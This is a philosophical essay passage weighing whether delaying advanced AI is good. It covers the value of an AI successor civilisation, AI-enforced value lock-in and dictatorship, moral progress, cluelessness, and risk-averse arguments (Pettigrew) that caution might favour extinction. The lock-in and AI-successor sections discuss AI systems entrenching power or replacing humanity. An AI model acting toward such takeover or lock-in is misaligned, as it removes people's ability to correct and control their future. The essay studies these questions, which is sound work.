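Other critics reply that AIs would want the wrong things. People care about friendship, beauty, fairness and much else, and an AI that did not learn to care about these things would have no reason to create a world that contained them. The author asks whose values these critics mean, since people disagree with one another, and suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the preference sounds. One critic simply says that he values what he values and sees no reason to be neutral between humanity and any AIs that killed it.

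A utilitarian needs a different reason to expect less from AIs, and *No Easy Eutopia* offers one. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others, so a civilisation that isn't trying to find them will probably miss most of the possible value. An AI that wanted to fill space with factories would be very unlikely to fill it with happiness by accident. But most people aren't aiming at the greatest possible welfare either. If a human civilisation would achieve only 3 per cent of the best possible value and an AI civilisation would achieve 2 per cent, k would be 0.67.

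According to the 2025 argument, we know too little to assume AIs would do worse, since they might also do better. That is true, but not knowing which is better does not make the two equal in expectation. If there is a 50 per cent chance that AIs feel nothing, their civilisation would have to be worth twice as much as ours in the other cases for k to average 1. This is possible, since digital minds might be happier than people and need fewer resources. If Sittler is right that those in control tend to have good lives, AIs might also fare better in charge than as human property. But they might create powerless minds of their own and treat them as badly as people treat chickens.

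On present evidence, an expected k well below 1 seems more reasonable, because AIs might lack feelings, concern for others, or both, while we know people have some of each. But there is little basis for an exact figure, and the table shows that the case for delay is very different if expected k is 0.5 than if it is zero.

Some people would reject the comparison because they do not think welfare is all that matters. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* describes recent theories on which extinction would be bad partly because humanity has value for its own sake, in addition to the welfare of future people. On such a theory, a happy AI civilisation would not fully make up for the loss of humanity, and preferring human survival would not be mere prejudice. People who hold this view can support a delay even if k is 1, but they cannot claim that their only aim is to produce the most welfare.

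## Whether more time would lead to better values

A bad present can itself be a reason for delay. If advanced AI locks in the values of its time, today's indifference to farmed animals could last for millions of years. The worse our values are now, on this argument, the more we would gain by waiting for better ones. It has three premises:

1. Advanced AI is likely to lock in the values that powerful people hold when it arrives.
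2. Values improve with time.
3. They improve faster before advanced AI than they would afterwards.

Without lock-in, people's values when AI arrived would matter much less. If values are getting worse, waiting would lock in worse values. And if AI would help people think more clearly about right and wrong, it might be better to get through the transition first and make permanent decisions afterward.

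### How advanced AI could fix values

No government has yet lasted for ever. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman list the usual reasons governments fall: foreign powers invade, rulers die, new technologies favour new values, and supporters rebel. They argue that advanced AI could remove all four causes.

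Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AI to enforce that constitution and gives it command of its robot police and soldiers. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so no single disaster can destroy them all. When a new kind of case comes up, it starts a fresh copy of the original AI and asks for a ruling. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what they meant. If some copies randomly drift from the original goal, the others can outvote them.

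Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could survive for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. But they mostly describe what would be feasible, and say much less about how likely anyone is to do it.

Values could also last because people design their successors. Most new minds may be AIs, and their makers will choose what the AIs want. A dictator would not need secret police to suppress dissent if every citizen had been designed to approve of him. A democracy could do something similar with good intentions. Moral views have changed partly because children disagreed with their parents, and parents who could choose their children's views might end that source of change. Adults might also make their own beliefs permanent, as in MacAskill's example of a religious zealot who makes himself unable to doubt.

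A third route is concentrated power. A country with a small lead in AI might quickly turn it into an overwhelming one. MacAskill thinks a global dictator would be more likely than the average person to be sadistic or psychopathic, and would never have to listen to an opposing argument. Even if several groups share power, the first to settle other star systems might keep them indefinitely if those systems are much easier to defend than to attack.

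Lock-in doesn't require perfect control from the start. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then use those twenty to gain another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and suspects that a group could already reach it. If so, a delay might come too late to prevent lock-in.

He estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate leaves most of the uncertainty to be resolved in later centuries, and it does not mean that there is a one-in-three chance of complete lock-in.

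Others are less sure. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of its own series' case that this century could shape the whole future, and calls the series' main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Large institutions may also decay from within as they suppress new ideas, whoever or whatever runs them. Death from aging may do less to limit tyranny than people assume. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged.

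A delay could itself make lock-in more likely. A lasting institution needs AI systems that reliably keep the goals people give them, and alignment research aims to produce such systems. If developers spend the extra years on alignment, they may reduce the risk of a takeover but also make it easier to lock in whatever values prevail at the time, which could preserve human rights or factory farming for a million years.

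### Attitudes and practice

The abolition of slavery is usually the first evidence given that values improve. Slavery was legal in much of the world 250 years ago, and today no government openly defends it. Women have gained the vote in nearly every country that holds elections. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, cites the World Values Survey, which finds that as societies industrialise and then move beyond industry, people care less about tradition and survival and more about self-expression. Most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre two centuries ago.

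Animals have gained some protection too. The European Union, for example, has banned the barren battery cage since 2012. But in practice, the treatment of animals has mostly worsened. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that factory farming did not exist in 1900, and that by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year.

People can say they care about animals far more than their purchases suggest. Most people in the Belgian survey mentioned earlier rated a bird's welfare range as equal to a human's, but Belgians still eat chicken. There are more people than in 1900, they have more money, and industrial methods have made meat cheap, so the same indifference now does far more harm. The growth of farming therefore doesn't show that people care less about animals than they did then.

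Whether a delay would help animals therefore depends on what AI would lock in. If AI makes meat substitutes so cheap that people can act on their stated values without sacrifice, attitudes matter most, and those may be improving. If it locks in existing laws and industries, practice matters most, and intensive farming has been growing for a century. In that case, a delay would have to last long enough for new attitudes to become law.

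Recent political history is a reason not to assume steady progress. Someone who called in 2005 for a twenty-year delay so that democracy could spread first would have been disappointed. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of the world's people living in autocracies at 74 per cent, up from 50 per cent in 2005, and counts 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic. According to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), 21 per cent of people live in countries it rates as free, down from 46 per cent two decades earlier.

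Those shares exaggerate the change in some ways, because reclassifying one large country can move them a lot. India, which Nord and colleagues class as an autocracy, has more than a sixth of the world's population. If every country counts equally, the average level of democracy is only 10 per cent below its 2012 peak and about where it was in 1995. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated as free in 2005, 76 have kept that rating ever since.

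For lock-in, however, the countries likely to build advanced AI matter most, and they are mostly large and rich. When Nord and colleagues weight countries by the size of their economies, democracy is at its lowest level in over 50 years and more than 36 per cent below its peak in 2000. They attribute the sharp drop in the latest year to the United States.

Democracy scores also depend heavily on expert judgement. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked instead at objective indicators, such as how well leaders in office do in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. Experts may have become gloomier, or leaders may have found subtler ways to undermine democracy that such indicators miss. Other political scientists have replied that the answer depends on how one defines democracy. Little and Meng's data also predate the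 changes of 2025. It seems safe to say that democracy has stopped spreading, but it is harder to establish how far it has declined.

Democracy can decline without ordinary people's values getting worse, since a coup can take away people's votes without changing their minds about voting. But if AI locks in the values of whoever holds power, a delay would help only if it improved those people's values or put people with better values in power.

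### A trend or a series of accidents

The long record of moral change looks better than the last twenty years, but the apparent progress may be partly an illusion. We judge the past by modern values, so history naturally seems to have moved towards them. A medieval bishop, judging by Christian values, would also have seen moral progress since pagan Rome.

People also disagree about what counts as progress. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider how a total utilitarian might see the fall in family size. If American women had continued to have at least four children each, the United States might now have over a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. On that view, the fall in family size has greatly reduced total welfare, though most people regard it as harmless or good.

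Even if the progress is real, its cause matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill give three explanations under which further progress after AI isn't assured, but these explanations have different implications for the years before AI.

Liberal values may have spread in a single historical episode that could easily have gone differently, for instance if Germany had won the Second World War. Many countries gave up slave trading because Britain pressured them to, which suggests a different leading power might have let it continue. If so, liberal values could already be losing ground, and delaying advanced AI might do harm.

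Perhaps modern economies favour liberal values, because free and educated people are more productive. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would continue once human labour has no economic value. That is a reason for delay, since the economy would keep encouraging better values for as long as employers need people.

Or countries may have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely. This incentive could weaken even without advanced AI, since globalisation has been declining.

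Past reforms also had help from the people who stood to gain. Enslaved people rebelled and wrote books, workers went on strike, and women marched. Chickens can't do any of this, and designers could make digital minds that never complain and even enjoy serving their owners. People passed the animal-protection laws without pressure from animals, so self-advocacy isn't essential, but those laws have done little to slow the growth of intensive farming. Progress toward rights for animals will therefore probably be slower than it was for humans. This weakens the argument for delay where it matters most, because the case that the present is bad rests mainly on animals.

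Progress may also come in jumps. As Mogensen noted about slavery, near-universal agreement can arrive fairly suddenly. An average improvement of 0.1 percentage points a year could mean a 1 per cent chance each year of a ten-point jump. A five-year delay would then have about a 5 per cent chance of including a jump, and would otherwise bring no improvement.

### Leaving the hard thinking until afterwards

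In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then take as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future is worth having before doing anything irreversible. Five more years of ordinary politics would hardly matter compared with centuries of careful thought.

AI might make this reflection far more productive. Bostrom compares today's great philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI to become better at moral reasoning than any human, and imagine each person running billions of simulations of how their views would develop over millions of years. Many moral disagreements also rest on disagreements about facts, such as what would happen if euthanasia were legal, and AI could help settle those.

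They still doubt that most people would end up agreeing on what is best and acting on it. Two walkers who set off from the same place will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way each goes, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. Similarly, people today may agree mainly because they haven't yet got very far in pursuing their goals. They all want health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose, but they might disagree completely about what to do once they had plenty of both.

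The argument applies whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, people might find them so strange that they refuse to act on them, or prefer not to learn them. If there aren't, people who start with different values may not end up with the same ones. Even people who agreed that only pleasure matters would have to choose among a vast range of possible pleasures, many of which no human has felt.

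People may also not want their values challenged. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and can help them act on it, and most people might choose an AI adviser in the same way. Greater wealth may not make people much more generous either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes but give away only about $50 billion.

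The two are more hopeful about compromise. Most people might want a pleasant human civilisation in the Milky Way and care little about other galaxies. A small group that wanted to create as much happiness as possible could then take the rest, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. A minority that cared about digital minds could also pay others to treat them well. These bargains require the minority to have something to bargain with, so they could fail if a few people held all the power. They could also fail if someone threatened to mistreat animals to extort resources from people who care about them.

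Given these possibilities, MacAskill now expects the future, if humanity survives, to achieve about 5 to 10 per cent of its potential value, up from his earlier estimate of below 1 per cent. On this view, a delay could do a lot of good without changing most people's minds, if it kept power widely spread and gave minorities a secure place in whatever came next.

The strongest reason to do some of the work before AI arrives is that people still have leverage over their rulers, who need workers, taxpayers and soldiers and have often had to make concessions to them. Once machines replace workers and police, a ruler could ignore a general strike. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly argue that coups would be much harder if a regime no longer depended on human supporters.

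But losing that leverage would matter more to some than to others. Animals have never had any, so they have less to lose and perhaps more to gain from cheap substitutes for animal products and better moral reasoning. People living under a government that might seize control of AI could lose their leverage permanently.

A hundred years of reflection would improve values as much as a five-year delay, even if they improved at only a twentieth of the speed. The difficulty is making sure the reflection takes place. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Whoever set it up would have to want to remain open to persuasion, and people could gain or lose that desire during a delay.

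### What five years would buy

Suppose that locking in today's values would give us a future worth 40 per cent of the best possible one, and that this figure rises by 0.1 percentage points a year. Waiting five years would raise it to 40.5 per cent. If the best future is worth a million present-years, the delay gains 5,000 present-years, while the added years themselves gain or lose only 5. If values decline at the same rate instead, the delay loses 5,000 present-years.

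These figures assume that civilisation is certain to come through the transition and that lock-in will certainly follow. The table instead uses, as before, a 60 per cent chance of a good transition, which the delay raises by one percentage point, and a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year. It gives the value of the delay in present-years, excluding the added years. In the right-hand column, lock-in follows only half of good transitions. After the other half, the future is worth 40 per cent regardless of when AI arrives.

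| Values during the delay | Lock-in certain | Lock-in half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Improve by 0.1 points a year | +5,800 | +4,300 |
| Stay the same | +2,800 | +2,800 |
| Decline by 0.1 points a year | −300 | +1,300 |

A small decline in values can therefore cancel a full percentage point of extra safety, though only if lock-in is close to certain.

Bad values leave more room for improvement, but the original argument doesn't show that they improve faster. If the figure rises by 0.1 points a year wherever it starts, five years add half a point whether the start is 10 per cent or 80 per cent. Worse values make waiting more worthwhile only if they improve more quickly, for example because the worst abuses are the easiest to recognise. If society closes a six-hundredth of the remaining gap each year, five years add about 0.75 points from a start of 10 per cent, 0.5 from 40 per cent and 0.17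 from 80 per cent. But a society could just as easily be stuck with bad values because the people who benefit from them are in charge.

How confident we need to be that values would improve depends on how much the delay improves safety. If it raises the chance of a good transition by one percentage point and lock-in is certain, it is worthwhile even for someone who thinks values have a 5 per cent chance of improving and a 95 per cent chance of declining. If it does nothing for safety, we would need to be at least 70 per cent confident that values would improve, because background risk counts against waiting. The record of the last twenty years does not justify that much confidence that values will improve over the next five.

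## Choosing when the signs are unknown

People may have to decide whether to delay advanced AI without knowing whether the present world is good on balance, or whether the future will be. The simplest approach is to average over the possibilities. If a year of the present world is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, five added years have an expected value of zero, and the decision depends on the rest of the calculation.

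The average depends on amounts as well as probabilities. If a present year has a 90 per cent chance of being worth +1 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −20, it is worth −1.1 on average, so added years count as a loss even though the present is probably good. Insects could easily produce such an imbalance because there are so many of them.

Learning whether the present is good or bad on balance is useful only if it could change the decision. Suppose a delay adds five years that are worth +5 if the present is good and −5 if it is bad, and the delay's other effects are worth +50. The total is then 55 or 45, so the delay is worthwhile either way. If the other effects are worth only +3, the total is 8 or −2. Someone who knew the present was bad could then avoid the delay, so if the two cases are equally likely, knowing the sign raises the average result from 3 to 4.

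The sign of the future matters much more than the sign of the present. In the earlier example, the future is worth either +1,000,000 or −1,000,000 present-years, so a delay that makes a safe transition one percentage point more likely gains or loses 10,000. If both signs are equally likely, learning the future's sign is worth 5,000 on average, while learning the present's sign is worth at most 2.5.

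If the good and bad futures are exactly equally likely, their effects cancel, and the value of delay depends only on the added years. But even a slight imbalance can outweigh those years. If the good future has a 50.1 per cent chance, the delay gains 20 on average from better odds, which is four times as much as the added years could gain or lose.

### Keeping the choice open

Uncertainty about the future can be a reason to wait. People may never be able to undo the launch of advanced AI, but if they wait, they can usually still launch it later. Waiting therefore has option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

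Suppose the future after launching advanced AI is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, and the future after deciding to do without it is worth 0. Launching now is worth 0 on average. If people wait five years, find out which future to expect, and launch only if it is good, they get an average of 50, plus the value of those five years, which may be negative.

This assumes that people learn the answer and act on it. Let h be the chance that they do so if the future would be bad, and suppose they otherwise launch anyway. Then:

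**value of waiting = 5 × v0 + 50 × h**

If v0 is +1, waiting is worthwhile even if nobody learns anything. If v0 is −1, waiting is worthwhile only if h is above 10 per cent. The worse the present is, the more confident we need to be in whoever decides later.

That confidence may be misplaced. A company might discover that its AI will create millions of suffering digital workers and launch it anyway, because its investors want their money back. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly worried that rulers might not call off expansion into space.

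Waiting can also close options. If computers become cheap enough for anyone to build advanced AI, people can no longer choose to do without it. A government that would sign a treaty this year may lose the next election. In the example, suppose a rival has a 50 per cent chance of launching just before the five years are up, without having learned anything. If v0 is −1, h must then be above 20 per cent.

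A delay is as irreversible as a launch for anyone who dies during it. A better decision in five years also can't undo the suffering of a hen who spent her life in a cage in the meantime. These losses are permanent, though the option value of waiting can outweigh them.

### When nobody can weigh the long-run effects

All these averages depend on probabilities, and some philosophers doubt that we can assign probabilities to the distant effects of our actions. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless form of this problem from a serious one.

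Helping an old woman across the road delays other people's journeys by a few seconds. This changes which children they conceive, and one of those children's descendants may become a dictator. But leaving her on the pavement could just as easily lead to a dictator. For every such story, there is an equally plausible one in which the opposite choice leads to the same result, so the expected effects cancel even though the actual effects will not.

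The problem is serious when there are good reasons on both sides that are not symmetrical. Greaves gives the example of bednets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size for generations, and there are reasonable arguments that this effect is good and others that it is bad. It would be arbitrary to treat those arguments as equally strong just because nobody knows how to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction between the two forms and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves thinks.

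A delay in AI resembles the bednets case because nobody has a standard way to weigh more time for safety research against the chance that careless rivals catch up, or better values against worse ones. One response is to use a range of probabilities, such as a 45 to 65 per cent chance that a delay helps, with no reason to settle on a particular figure. If the delay will either raise or lower the odds of a good transition by two percentage points, and the future is worth a million present-years, the expected value of the delay is between −2,000 and +6,000 present-years.

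Greaves considers several rules for such cases. Under a permissive rule, an option is acceptable unless another is better across the whole range, so people may delay or not. Under a strict rule, an option is acceptable only if no other is better anywhere in the range, so neither choice is acceptable. Whether the present is good or bad on balance doesn't settle the matter, since five good years move the range only to −1,995 to +6,005. Greaves also allows that a sceptic may be right that people should just settle on their own probabilities and act on them.

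More recent work argues that the problem goes deeper, because many important consequences have not occurred to anyone. Someone weighing up the first cars might have thought of accidents but not of climate change. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a summary of a longer series of essays, argues as follows:

1. To prefer one action to another for the good of everyone, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rate it higher.
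2. If we understand the consequences too vaguely, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any action is that vague.
4. So we cannot justify preferring any action to any other on these grounds.

This would apply to delaying advanced AI as much as to launching it. It would not make every choice arbitrary, because people could still act from compassion or follow rules such as not lying.

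DiGiovanni argues that we can't ignore unknown effects by assuming they are as likely to be good as bad. He says that not knowing whether they are good or bad doesn't mean they balance, and that discovering one new consideration should change what we expect of the others. One could reply that our best guesses need only be slightly better than chance, but he says we have no direct evidence that they are, at least on questions this large.

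*The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) objects that it is unclear where we should stop trusting our best guesses. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* (2026) recommends beginning with the reasons for and against particular actions instead of total welfare. These objections have some force when applied to delaying AI. It is hard to judge whether a year of testing makes a particular AI system safer, but much easier than judging whether the delay makes the universe better over billions of years. But we could answer the first question and still not know whether survival would be good in the long run.

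### Letting near-term effects decide

If we can't weigh the long-run effects, perhaps we should decide based on the effects we can weigh. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a formal theory. It compares giving to a malaria charity with giving to one that grants wishes to sick children. The malaria charity does 10 units of good for a child it saves, and the wish charity does 1 unit for a child whose wish it grants. When effects on future generations are included, the wish charity is worth 6, but the malaria charity is worth anywhere from −60 to +15. If we set future generations aside, the malaria charity is better, by 10 units to 1.

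One version of the theory sets aside each individual for whom we can't tell which option is better. Another looks for the largest groups of individuals for which we can tell. Kollin and colleagues prefer the group version because the individual version can favour an option whose total is worse however things turn out. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the individual version.

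Under this approach, whether a delay is good seems to depend only on whether the present world is good or bad on balance, because if we set aside everything after the transition, only the added years remain. But the result depends on exactly what we set aside.

Suppose a delay would keep a factory farm open in 2032, whereas AI would otherwise have transformed the site by then. We can predict fairly well what life would be like for the individual hens that would hatch there. If their lives would be bad, and never existing is worth 0 to them, those lives count against the delay.

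Kollin and colleagues suggest that it may work better to consider places and times when thinking about the distant future. We would then compare the farm in 2032 with whatever AI would otherwise have put there that year. On this approach, a bad present is not enough to count against the delay, because the same place might be even worse after the transition. If we can't tell which would be worse, we have to set that place and time aside too.

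Even if we consider individuals, there may be no overall answer. A delay might be good for people and bad for hens. If we didn't know how to compare these effects, we would have no reason to prefer either group.

The 2025 argument about AI successors uses a simpler version of this reasoning. On this view, the long-run arguments for and against delay are too weak to support a firm position, but it is much clearer that faster progress would help people alive today. The argument therefore supports speed, with adequate safety measures. A further reason given is that if we relied on the long-run arguments, we might keep changing strategy whenever weak evidence moved our estimate from 49 to 51 per cent.

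This reasoning seems to apply to animals as well as people. The life of a hen who will hatch on a factory farm next year is easier to predict than when AI will cure cancer. Counting only those alive today would leave out most such hens, but it would also leave out children born next year. Someone who counts those children but not the hens needs a reason to treat humans differently, and the same writer criticised supporters of delay for relying on a preference for the human species.

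Focusing on the near term doesn't remove the danger from AI either. Bostrom found optimal waits of several years, so a delay can be good for people alive today.

Supporters of delay can also reply that weak evidence about the long run still matters when so much is at stake. Kollin and colleagues report that Greaves and MacAskill don't think any reasonable range of probabilities is wide enough to undermine the case for focusing on the far future. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident, because even careful efforts can backfire. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon.

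### Whether caution favours extinction

Someone unsure whether the future will be good may also be more worried about the worst outcomes than attracted by the best ones. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that this greater worry could be a reason to want humanity to die out sooner.

He starts with a birdwatcher who can either be sure of seeing 49 new species or take a 50 per cent chance of seeing 100. Each new species gives her the same amount of pleasure. The gamble has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the sure thing. A theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak allows this by giving more weight to the worse outcomes of a choice. The weight of each outcome is:

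**R(chance of doing at least this well) − R(chance of doing better)**

The function R describes someone's attitude to risk. If R(x) = x, the weights are the probabilities. If R(x) = x^1.5, the birdwatcher values the 50 per cent chance of 100 species at about 35 species, so she would rather be sure of seeing 36.

Pettigrew applies the theory to four possible futures. One unit is a year of extraordinary happiness for one person. The weights here use R(x) = x^1.5.

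| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 3.2 in 100 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 15 in 100 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but someone this averse to risk gives it only about a fifth of the weight. Making survival more likely, without changing what survival would be like, raises the chances of both futures. Judged by expected value, a charity that prevents extinction does enormous good. Judged with this much aversion to risk, it does harm, and a charity working for a painless end to humanity does good.

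Pettigrew then argues that even people who like risk may have to accept this conclusion. He imagines a climber leading a group of eight, roped together, on a dangerous mountain. He thinks she should turn back if three of them would rather do so than risk serious injury, even though the other five would go on. He concludes that when a choice could harm other people, we should give extra weight to the most cautious of them. Since most people dislike risk, and future people probably will too, we should be cautious on their behalf.

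He doesn't say that anyone should act on this. Many people will take the conclusion as proof that one of the assumptions is wrong, and he is agnostic about what to conclude. But he thinks some obvious replies fail. Including animals and digital minds makes the happy future better and the miserable one worse, so it doesn't restore the case for survival. Great art and knowledge might restore it if they made the happy future two or three times as valuable, but with an exponent of 1.6 instead of 1.5, even eight times would not be enough.

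If Pettigrew is right, a cautious person should worry about a delay that only makes survival more likely, but a delay that people used to prevent miserable futures would be very different. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that it is always better to replace a miserable future with a happy or mediocre one than with extinction, however cautious we are. We could therefore use a delay to work directly against permanent dictatorship or factory farming.

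Trying to bring about extinction could also make a miserable future more likely. Voluntary extinction would need everyone to take part, as even the founder of a movement for it admits. Other methods, such as war or rushing to build dangerous AI, might leave survivors in terrible conditions.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk. The climber may have to turn back simply because she shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. And a choice about the future can change who exists. They imagine a woman who could have a cautious child now, with an uncertain future, or a bold child later, with a secure one. The cautious child would favour the secure life and the bold child would favour the gamble, so if she adopts the attitude of whichever child she has, she should have had the other. A delay in AI would also change who is born,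 so it could raise the same problem.

Caution can even undermine the case for keeping options open. In another of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, there is a 70 per cent chance that our planet and another will both become wonderful, worth +100 each, and a 30 per cent chance that both will become terrible, worth −100 each. With R(x) = x², this gamble isn't worth taking on either planet. Humanity can die out now, or first wait for technology that has a 50 per cent chance of letting it end civilisation on the other planet too. Waiting scores −15.5, compared with −2 for dying out now, even though it seems the obvious choice for someone who rejects the gamble. This is because the new possibility of two empty planets takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find this puzzling, and it is a reason to doubt the theory as well as the value of waiting.

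### Dividing the decision between moral views

Someone may also be unsure which moral view is right. One approach is to multiply the value of an option under each view by the probability that the view is correct, then add the results. Suppose a five-year delay is worth +10,000 on the total view, because it improves the odds of a good long-term future, and −5 on a view that counts only the added years. Someone who gives the total view a 10 per cent chance of being right gets 1,000 − 4.5, or about +996. By this method, the delay is worthwhile if the total view has more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being right.

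The long-term future therefore dominates even for people who think it probably doesn't matter. Pettigrew notes that Greaves and MacAskill go further and think the expected benefits of helping the long-term future are so large that people should prioritize it even if consequences are only part of morality.

But this method requires a common scale, and it isn't clear how many happy lives are equivalent to a broken promise or a violated right. It can also make the choice depend on very unlikely views. For example, the view that nothing can outweigh extreme suffering could override everything else, even with a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Someone who lets the long-term future dominate because of its size has to explain why this view should not dominate too.

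Bostrom and Ord have suggested a different approach, called a moral parliament. We imagine that each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely we think it is to be right, and that the delegates bargain and vote. Suppose 40 of 100 delegates speak for the long-term future, 35 for people alive today and 25 for animals. The long-term delegates can't win just by pointing to the size of the future, so they have to offer the others something.

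The delegates might agree to a two-year pause on the most powerful systems, with medical AI exempt and new money for meat substitutes. The terms would depend on whether the present world is good or bad on balance. If the added years would be bad because of factory farms, the animals' delegates would want more in return for their votes, such as a ban on cages before the pause began.

In a parliament, a view with a majority of the delegates could ignore the rest. Letting one randomly chosen delegate's vote decide would give the majority a reason to bargain, since it could no longer be sure of winning. The result would still depend on how we divided the seats, and treating two versions of one view as separate parties could change which deals were possible.

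Kollin and colleagues suggest that their theory could also help with moral uncertainty. We might set aside any moral view on which we can't tell whether a delay is good, and decide using the rest. If the long-term effects are impossible to weigh, the 40 long-term delegates would have to abstain, leaving the decision to the delegates for people alive today and for animals. Those delegates might still disagree about whether five more years like the present would be worth having.
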